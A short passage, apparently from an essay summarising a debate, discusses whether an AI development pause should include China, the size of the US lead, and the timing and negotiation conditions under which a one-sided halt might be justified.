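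The objection about China is weaker when the pause includes China. thezvi thinks the US lead is large enough to manage the risk even if China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and Lifland disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible, and if he wouldn't, they disagree about the size of *D* and *H*.

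Lifland's fallback also depends on timing, because a one-sided halt uses up the lead that US developers would need to resume slowly. Before stopping, the government would have to decide how long to negotiate and what evidence would show that the talks had failed.
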